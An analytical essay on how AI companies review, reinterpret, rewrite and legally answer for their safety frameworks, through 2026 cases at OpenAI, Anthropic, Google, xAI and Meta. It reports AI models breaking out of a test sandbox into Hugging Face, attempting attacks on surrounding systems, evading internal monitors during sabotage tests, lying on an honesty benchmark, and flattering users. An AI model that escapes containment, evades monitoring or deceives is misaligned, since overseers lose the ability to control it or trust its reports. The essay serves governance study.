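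Automation can shorten a test without making it worse, but some problems take time to find. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Former staff also said that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model instead of the one it released, and the company replied that the versions were basically identical. The number of days spent testing is less useful to know than how many hours experts spent on each model, how close the tested version was to the final one, and whether anyone could still change the release date when the results arrived.

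### Warnings that did not stop a launch

Before the wider launch of Bing's chatbot, OpenAI warned Microsoft not to integrate GPT-4 too quickly, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. OpenAI cautioned that reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time. Microsoft went ahead, then restricted the chatbot's responses after they attracted attention. Although OpenAI had developed the model, it could apparently only advise on this launch.

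In May 2025, OpenAI published an unusually frank account of a similar mistake of its own. It had just withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with them too readily. Before the launch, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the formal evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so the company released it. OpenAI called this the wrong decision and said it would block future launches over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when the other measurements were favourable.

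The testers had noticed the problem, and nobody appears to have hidden their opinion from the people in charge. But OpenAI had no rule that gave their opinion any weight when the numbers were favourable, and it introduced one only after an embarrassing failure.

Google's launch of its chatbot Bard is the best-documented case of company leaders going ahead despite a negative review. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Jen Gennai, who led the company's AI governance team, had overruled a risk evaluation in which her staff said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders from research, product and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

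By Gennai's account, the appeal worked as designed, and the review probably affected the terms of the launch. But the people who heard the appeal included those who most wanted a rival to ChatGPT. Google's managers had been much stricter a few years earlier. According to the Wall Street Journal, they repeatedly turned down engineers who wanted to release an earlier chatbot, and at least once said it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The technology had since improved, so some change in the decision was reasonable, but the arrival of a competitor probably explains a good part of the change too.

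### Meta's chatbot rules and automated reviews

Reviewers can also do their work on time, with full authority, and approve something they should have rejected. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages setting out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to give false medical information and to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

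Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were errors and conflicted with its policies, and it removed them after Reuters asked about them. It also acknowledged that it had enforced its rules inconsistently.

None of the four conditions would have prevented this, because the reviewers could have refused and didn't. Each of the several departments involved may have checked only its own part, such as whether the rules were legal, and assumed that another had considered whether they were decent. Reuters did not establish that this was the reason. A written policy can also influence daily work for the worse. Contractors who rated chatbot answers by these rules would have been training the chatbot to follow them.

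A few months earlier, NPR had reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Previously, human reviewers had to approve an update to Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp before users received it. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, along with a list of requirements. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met them.

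Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. NPR had seen internal documents in which the company considered automation for more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. An automated check doesn't skip questions when a deadline is close, and it could free reviewers to spend longer on difficult products. But it depends on what the product team writes in the questionnaire. A team that doesn't recognize a risk won't describe it, but a human reviewer might ask about it.

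### Reviews that blocked or narrowed a product

Internal review boards do sometimes block or restrict AI projects. In 2021, Reuters described several such decisions at Google, Microsoft and IBM. After weeks of discussion, Google's cloud division declined to build an AI system to help a financial company decide whom to lend money to, because the system could perpetuate bias. Google also blocked new features for analysing people's emotions. Microsoft restricted its software for imitating voices, which could restore speech to people who had lost it but could also produce convincing fakes. IBM rejected a client's request for an advanced facial recognition system.

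These panels met most of the four conditions, and they changed what engineers built or whom they built it for. But the products were fairly minor. A company like Google loses far less by turning down one bank's project than by delaying its answer to ChatGPT. The information also came from interviews with the companies' own ethics leaders, who had good reason to mention their successes.

More recent delays at AI labs involve bigger products, but the role of review bodies in them is less clear. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the release of Astra while it strengthened its security (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A day earlier, a US senator had written to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding information about their security practices, and both companies had recently disclosed incidents involving their models. Even if a committee recommended the delay, senior managers had plenty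 of other reasons to agree to it. It is equally unclear how much a review body influenced the withdrawal of the GPT-6.1 Astra release.

Successful reviews also leave less evidence than failed ones. If a company cancels a product before announcing it, outsiders don't know to ask about it, and a short delay looks like any other software delay. Companies want to keep unreleased products secret from rivals, and their lawyers may worry that a written record of staff calling a product dangerous could damage the company in court if a later version hurt someone. Employees are more likely to contact a journalist when a launch went ahead over their objections than when managers listened to them.

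The known cases therefore overstate how often review fails, though nobody can say by how much. They are still useful for showing where a process can break down.

### Who decides now

OpenAI's review structure has stayed roughly the same since late 2023. At that time, The Edge Singapore reports, the preparedness team was to send monthly reports to the Safety Advisory Group, and the board could reverse a release decision by Altman and his colleagues. The board now does this work through a Safety and Security Committee. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that Altman left that committee in September 2024 and that Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it.

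The other companies give the final decision to executives. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires one of several internal councils to approve the safety case for a model that has reached a capability threshold before general release. Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, executives who oversee AI governance receive the test results and a recommendation. Microsoft (2023) had promised that experts independent of the product team would try to break any high-risk system before release, which should separate testing from the pressure to ship.

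| Company | Who reviews | Who decides on release | Who can overrule them | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Senior leadership | Safety and Security Committee of the board | System cards |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, with internal teams | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board of directors, through its general authority | System cards, risk reports, findings of outside reviewers |
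| Google DeepMind | Safety and responsibility teams | Internal safety councils | No appeal body named in the framework | Model cards and reports on its framework tests |
| Microsoft | Product teams and independent testers | Executives who oversee AI governance | No appeal body named in the framework | Annual report on responsible AI |

None of the four routinely publishes how often its reviewers have objected to a release or what happened when they did. On paper, OpenAI's committee comes closest to having a veto. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreement with Delaware's attorney general confirmed that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own thresholds for release. Soon after, the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release. He declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

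## Reinterpreting or rewriting the rule instead of changing the work

A review committee can only hold a company to the rules the company has written. When one of those rules conflicts with a planned release, the company can change its plan, decide that the rule doesn't cover this case, or amend the rule. Only changing the plan makes engineers do what the rule originally required.

A narrow reading of a rule is harder to spot than an amendment, because the text stays the same, while companies usually publish amendments with an explanation. The Midas Project, an advocacy group, looks for narrow readings by comparing what companies promised with what they released. Gallagher describes three cases for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The group campaigns for stricter rules, so its reading of a disputed clause needs checking against the text.

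### OpenAI and the misalignment safeguards

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, its safety report on a new coding model. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company had treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out.

A table in the framework describes the risk at each threshold in one column and lists the safeguards in another. For High cybersecurity, OpenAI requires security controls and protection against misuse by customers. "For large-scale internal deployment", it also requires safeguards against misalignment, the danger that the model itself acts against its developers' wishes. A model that is good at hacking and widely used inside the company might be able to get around the systems that monitor it.

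OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but the system reviewed activity only afterwards. The company acknowledged that this would not have been adequate for the report on such safeguards that its framework calls for. It also wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, meaning they can carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this.

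The framework's wording gives OpenAI some support. The risk column describes models that could get around the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. If the safeguards exist to deal with that risk, a model without long-range autonomy might not need them.

But the column listing the safeguards has no such condition. A second table already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and High capability in any category. On OpenAI's reading, then, the line about cybersecurity adds very little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

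The framework also lets OpenAI cite a lack of autonomous capability when it argues that a model is safe from misalignment. The company could have applied the rule and then made that case in a safeguards report. But it would have needed good evidence, and it admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen the model still finding new results on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. This makes the lack of a good test more worrying, though it is not the same as running an attack without direction.

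OpenAI could not rule out that the model had dangerous hacking abilities, so it assumed the model had them. It could not measure the model's autonomy well either, but there it made the opposite, more convenient assumption.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and, as a result, state law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI replied that the model had completed its full testing and governance process, that its Safety Advisory Group had agreed about the model's autonomy, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

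The critics' reading fits the text better, although OpenAI may be telling the truth about what it meant. The timing also counts against the company, which announced the ambiguity when the clause first applied to one of its models and resolved it in favour of the release.

Other parts of the High classification did lead to work. OpenAI added a system that screens requests about hacking, required some users to verify their identity, and had outside testers spend 3,526 hours attacking the screening. The testers found six complete universal jailbreaks. OpenAI promised to fix them but did not consider them a reason to delay. The policy seems to have influenced what engineers built to stop customers misusing the model much more than how the company protected itself from the model.

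Fortune (2026) reported that critics similarly asked in July 2026 whether the models that broke into Hugging Face had already reached the Critical threshold, and that OpenAI did not answer directly.

### Google's duty to retest and xAI's limit on lying

In its framework, Google commits to running new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

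The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had also run more safety tests on the updated version and that these supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, and Google published separate safety documentation for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and that the public had used it for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

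This inference is plausible, but the case is weaker than OpenAI's. Extra reasoning time accounts for some of the gap in scores, so a comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer. The passage the Midas Project quotes also requires Google to evaluate an updated model, which Google says it did. If that is true, Google followed that part of its framework but gave outsiders no way to confirm it. Either way, the words "meaningful" and "material" give Google wide discretion in interpreting the framework.

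Elon Musk's company xAI had a much more exact rule. In August 2025 it published a framework that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test.

According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. She replies that loss of control may be a greater danger with coding agents, because they take actions. Her argument is persuasive, since a model that misreports what it has done to a company's software could do more damage than a dishonest chatbot.

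The rule was read narrowly even though it set a precise number, and the disagreement was about which models the limit covered rather than about the score. The rule also came too late to influence how xAI trained this model, which must have been almost finished, so following it would have meant delaying the release or retraining the model.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit. Its engineers may have trained the model until it passed, which would be an effect of the policy. A result so close to the line also raises the possibility that they made the model better at this test without making it much more honest elsewhere.

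### Why Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause

Anthropic openly rewrote its policy. Its first version, in 2023, committed the company to pausing training or delaying releases if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Karnofsky gave several reasons, including the old policy's effect on the company's own judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would in practice have forced the company to stop. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, as Gallagher also notes. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he did not want its staff to keep working under that pressure.

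Any safety framework that ties large consequences to test results can have this problem. The results are often uncertain enough for people's hopes to influence how they interpret them, as OpenAI's treatment of autonomy shows.

Karnofsky also argued that capability thresholds had turned out to be much less clear than he and others expected. Since activating ASL-3, Anthropic had been unable to show whether the biological risk was low or high. Anthropic explained that longer studies don't easily settle the matter because companies have released more powerful models by the time the studies finish. Karnofsky expected this uncertainty to last a long time. A company that stopped during it could not show others why they should stop too, and he feared that people would think the company was raising a false alarm.

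He did not expect rivals to follow Anthropic's example. He thought some companies close behind it would treat a pause as an opportunity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, similarly told Time magazine that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic could have kept the commitment until it was about to break it. Karnofsky thought that would have been worse, because the old requirements were already distorting decisions every day, and abandoning them at the last moment would have encouraged other companies to do the same. He accepted that regulators might conclude companies won't make AI safe on their own, which he thought was true.

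These reasons are consistent with one another, and some of them hurt Anthropic's commercial image, which makes them more credible. But they all depend on the judgement that a pause by one company would achieve little. Someone who thinks a pause by a leading lab would alarm governments into acting could accept everything Karnofsky says about pressure and ambiguity and still want to keep the commitment.

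### Qualified support and a charge of broken promises

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked the new policy at first, mostly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they became more positive after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. As they saw it, Anthropic could keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and use an exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third option because they thought the company should be honest about its constraints rather than leave in place a promise it would not keep.

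Williams and Freund still worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They argued that if competition was the real obstacle, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models.

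They also described less noticed changes. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to produce a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy raises the threshold to a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic now only recommends that the industry produce such a case. For the staff who would have had to write it, this may matter sooner than the loss of a pause that few people expected to happen. But Anthropic also added a promise to try to match a rival's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same.

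Mowshowitz (thezvi) accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He agreed that it was better to announce the change early than to break the policy quietly later, and he did not think the company should pause purely because it had once said it would. He objected that Anthropic had benefited from seeming more committed than it was.

He supported this with statements from the people involved. Soon after the first policy came out, a critic complained that it left unclear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions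 clearly, not that they would never change.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its policy. The first version had an exception for an "extreme emergency", and the second allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without similar protection. Habryka acknowledged that Karnofsky had been more cautious than some of his colleagues about how binding these policies were.

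But the exception doesn't fully cover what Anthropic did. It applied only if a rival had crossed the threshold or was about to, so that Anthropic would add only a little risk by going ahead. It also required Anthropic to admit the danger and press the US government to act. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can cross a threshold first. Anthropic had a formal right to make this change, but anyone who relied on what its employees said about pausing has good reason to feel misled.

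Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time when doing so significantly hurt the company. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to hold back new advanced models could meet that condition, depending on how long the pause lasts.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI added an exception for competition to its framework. It announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the sentence drew immediate criticism.

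The full clause is stricter than that sentence suggests. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that its own adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. It must also publicly acknowledge any adjustment, so outsiders should at least find out if the company uses the clause.

The reasoning behind the clause works best for misuse. If a rival's unprotected model would already help someone make a weapon, blocking the same request to OpenAI's model prevents less harm, because the attacker can use the rival's model instead. The reasoning is weak for other dangers, such as a model escaping its controls, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to escape. Yet the clause applies to every risk category in the framework, including cybersecurity, where the risk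 of escape is the reason for the misalignment safeguards.

The clause can also lead several companies to lower their safeguards in turn. Suppose one company releases a model with weak safeguards, and a second lowers its own to slightly above that level. A third company with the same clause can now lower its safeguards too. Each stays more protective than the company it is responding to, but the overall level falls. OpenAI included the condition about staying more protective to avoid a race to the bottom, but the condition only slows the process.

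### Whether a rule can bind the company that wrote it

These cases suggest a general argument that safety policies don't bind anyone:

1. A policy binds a company only if it sometimes makes the company act against its other interests.
2. A company can reinterpret or amend its own policy whenever following it would go against those interests.
3. A company that can do this always will.
4. Therefore, a safety policy never makes a company act against its other interests, and so it does not bind the company.

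The first premise is nearly true by definition, and the second is true of every voluntary policy discussed here. The third is the weakest, because a company that changes a rule has to explain the change to journalists, customers and its own staff, some of whom may have joined because of the policy.

A company that cares only about its own burden will follow a rule in a particular case when doing so is less burdensome than reinterpreting or amending the rule. The policy can therefore make such a company accept a modest burden, but it fails when the burden becomes large enough.

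This fits Anthropic's history fairly well. The company accepted the expense of the ASL-3 safeguards but changed the policy when the next level threatened to stop its work. The change also took effort. Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, during which the old requirements stayed in place and, by his account, affected decisions daily.

How much criticism a company draws for changing a rule also depends on how it makes the change. Anthropic's rewrite drew headlines about a retreat from its safety commitments. OpenAI's reinterpretation appeared in a note deep in a long technical document and might have gone unnoticed if an advocacy group had not been looking for it. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer a narrow reading to an open amendment, even though an amendment is more honest.

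A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that *k* is too small to matter where the danger is greatest. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would easily discard scaling policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training runs would not tolerate lost profits. The stakes grow as models become more capable, while embarrassment probably doesn't grow as fast. Each retreat may also make the next one easier. Once people stop believing a company's promises, the company has less to lose by breaking another, and a rival that does the same can say it wasn't the first.

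Revising a policy isn't always a failure, since a company that couldn't change its rules would be stuck with its mistakes. Karnofsky thought some of the old requirements had led staff to put effort into the wrong things. Revisions deserve more suspicion when they remove a burden just before it would apply, as when Anthropic narrowed its definition of an insider threat eight days before it activated ASL-3. Version 3.0 is a mixed case, since Anthropic made it before reaching the next thresholds but expected it might reach them within two years.

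### What the law adds

Laws can make a policy harder to ignore. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also bars developers from making misleading statements about whether they comply. According to National Law Review, they must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Every three months, they must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models.

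SB 53 allows a developer to rewrite its framework, but if the change is significant, the developer must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law thus requires the kind of explanation that Anthropic gave voluntarily, but it sets no standard for what counts as a good reason. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the requirement to Nolan as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

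New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. Illinois has passed a law on similar subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union says more than SB 53 does about what a framework must contain. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework (as quoted by METR) and to describing how they will assess and reduce risks. A company that published a few vague paragraphs and followed them perfectly could satisfy much of SB 53 but would have trouble arguing that they were state of the art.

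| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of enforcement | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |

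The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Gallagher cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching an annual rate of $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, the company took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A fine of 3% of revenue would have been around $600 million, which is much harder to dismiss as a cost of doing business. But even a small fine would come with an official finding that the company had broken its word, and an investigation can force it to hand over documents it would never publish.

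### Separate documents for regulators

Making a framework legally binding gives companies a reason to promise less in it. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, while its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. The Midas Project says the legal document is much thinner and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant with it, because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

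OpenAI has made the same division between its Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, and its Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework is stricter in some respects. It covers attempts to manipulate the public, a risk OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and it applies to incidents with more than 50 deaths, while the Preparedness Framework addresses incidents with thousands.

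But the legal document is less specific about what engineers must build. It describes three levels of cyberattack ability, and in it OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" without listing the safeguards for each level. It also has no equivalent of the disputed line about misalignment safeguards. If a regulator judged a model like GPT-5.3-Codex only against this document, the critics could not point to a clause as clear as the one they accused OpenAI of breaking.

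There is a reasonable defence of having two documents. If a company's only framework were legally binding, its lawyers would probably insist on making it vague, and staff would lose the detailed, demanding version they use. But with two documents, the promises that most influence daily work are the hardest for regulators to enforce.

The law also leaves the company to interpret its own rules until someone challenges it. When OpenAI decided that its framework was ambiguous, no outside body had to agree before it released the model. Gallagher compares this with financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a government agency oversees it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to set the right standards. Both could be right, since an independent body could interpret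 a company's rules without writing them.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

When Fortune asked about the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 involved models still under test and did not trigger any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. OpenAI had opposed the law, so this was a notable change, but it came when the company was under heavy criticism and had just decided to rewrite its own framework.

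On 3 August, fifteen other state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They relied on consumer protection and privacy law, and did not mention the company's frameworks as a legal duty. They told OpenAI to stop tests that push its models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly, and to preserve its records of safety procedures for testing and of any concerns or recommendations about extra safeguards. If those records come out in court, they could show whether staff knew about a written procedure and followed it, which outsiders almost never see.

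California opened a formal investigation into the breach and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice also said in its announcement that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Attorney General Rob Bonta said around the same time that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). On 1 September, a month after its enforcement powers began, the European Commission asked more than 30 AI companies for information about safety, security and copyright (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

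By early December 2026, none of this had led to a reported fine for breaking a safety framework. The most serious action so far is a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in mid-November. In the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the accusations as making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance.

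States have long brought both kinds of claim against companies in other industries, so California could win without a court deciding whether OpenAI followed its framework. The deception claim could still matter for voluntary policies. If a court accepts that a company can mislead the public through its safety statements, a promise may carry legal risk even if the company kept it out of the document it wrote for regulators.

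## Pausing or withholding a model when a threshold is near

Courts may eventually decide how firmly a safety policy binds the company that wrote it. For now, the strongest outward sign that a policy is binding is a company's decision to stop training a model or hold back a finished one. The company loses time to its rivals, so it is unlikely to do this only for show. But the decision is evidence for the policy only if the policy caused it, and companies also stop work because something has gone wrong or because officials are watching.

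OpenAI halted work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, and it published enough about the earlier halts to distinguish some of their causes.

### The breach and the first halt

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's strongest released model, and an unreleased model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, counts at least three such escapes in three weeks, during tests in which OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards.

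The company admitted that its monitoring was not running on the unreleased model, whose abilities it had underestimated. Constantin reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said afterwards, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected." Any framework that ties safeguards to measured ability can leave a model unmonitored when the measurements underestimate what it can do.

OpenAI responded by stopping research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon gave researchers a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. Researchers had to move experiments into stronger sandboxes. Engineers rebuilt the research network so that an attacker who took over one service could not use it to reach the internet or other internal systems, and they reduced standing privileges. OpenAI wrote that the work had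 caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra. During the pause, staff attacked the training environments to look for weaknesses and extended the monitoring to more environments.

### The Critical finding

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches that threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal.

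OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. The company paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection of the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

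Eleven days later, engineers still had not moved a significant number of Astra training runs and evaluations into the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so researchers studying how to control the model could expect to restart before those trying to make it more capable.

Staff who wanted Astra as a coding assistant had to wait as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more staff got the model. According to the card, OpenAI's framework required safeguards for internal use because Astra was good at hacking and could act autonomously. This is consistent with the company's narrow reading of the rule in the GPT-5.3-Codex case, under which the rule now applied.

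The monitoring was the most measurable burden. OpenAI estimated that it took 20% extra computing power, so a team that had to cover it from a fixed budget could do about 17% less work (1 − 1/1.2).

OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for a future version of Astra, on hold while it ran smaller experiments to check the model's behaviour and test the safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place.

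Meanwhile, in further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On this version, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

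On 1 September, OpenAI rated the model Critical. The published examples fall a little short of "many" critical systems, so the company seems to have chosen the less convenient rating when the evidence was uncertain. It had done the opposite when it assessed GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy.

### Releasing Astra with restrictions

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the pause. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got the model first. Only a handful of partners were to receive its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, according to Fortune (2026).

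Engineers had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. It refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. They also built a version of the internal monitoring system for customers' use of the model, which can stop a customer's task if it detects the model doing something unauthorized. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would also prevent some legitimate security work.

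The framework allows a release if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decided that Astra's did. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticized this part of the 2025 version, saying it "isn't much of a commitment" because the framework doesn't state how sure the company has to be.

OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem, using the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face breach. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. However, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that the absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that Astra was reliable elsewhere.

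OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI was therefore spending heavily on monitoring that its new model could partly evade. A reasonable person could still favour release, since the model had other safeguards and seemed better behaved, but the framework gave OpenAI's leaders no standard of proof for weighing these results.

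### What the framework required

The 2025 framework is much stricter about Critical models than OpenAI's actions might suggest. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of any model at that level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet specified any. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it before the update.

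On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had written the missing standard, but it stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. The company could defend this in two ways. First, on 7 August it had determined only that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, not that it was. Second, the controls it introduced over the following weeks could count as the missing standard, in which case work that met them could continue.

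The second defence is reasonable, but it means OpenAI wrote the standard while deciding which work could go on. A company in that position has an incentive to set a standard it can meet quickly. Without a standard, engineers also had no list of protections to build in advance. Anthropic had the same trouble preparing for ASL-4. An earlier update could have prompted some of the work that OpenAI ended up rushing through in a few weeks.

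On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to bring the new safeguards together across training and release, and to take more account of the environments in which models operate. It does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. Its November assessment of GPT-6.2 still used the High and Critical levels and the three risk categories from the 2025 framework.

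For several months, the rules that most affected OpenAI's researchers, such as mandatory monitoring and the 30-minute deadline for dismissing an alarm, were ones OpenAI had announced in blog posts. If the next framework includes these rules, OpenAI will comply with those parts from the first day because it already follows them.

### Separating the threshold from the breach

The breach and the evidence about Astra did not contribute equally to each of OpenAI's summer changes.

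| Step | Trigger OpenAI named | Could the breach alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Breach | Yes |
| Pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks | Mainly the breach | Yes |
| Monitoring training and tests with tools for models at Sol's level or above | Both | Probably |
| Stopping Astra work that fell short of the new controls | Critical finding | Partly |
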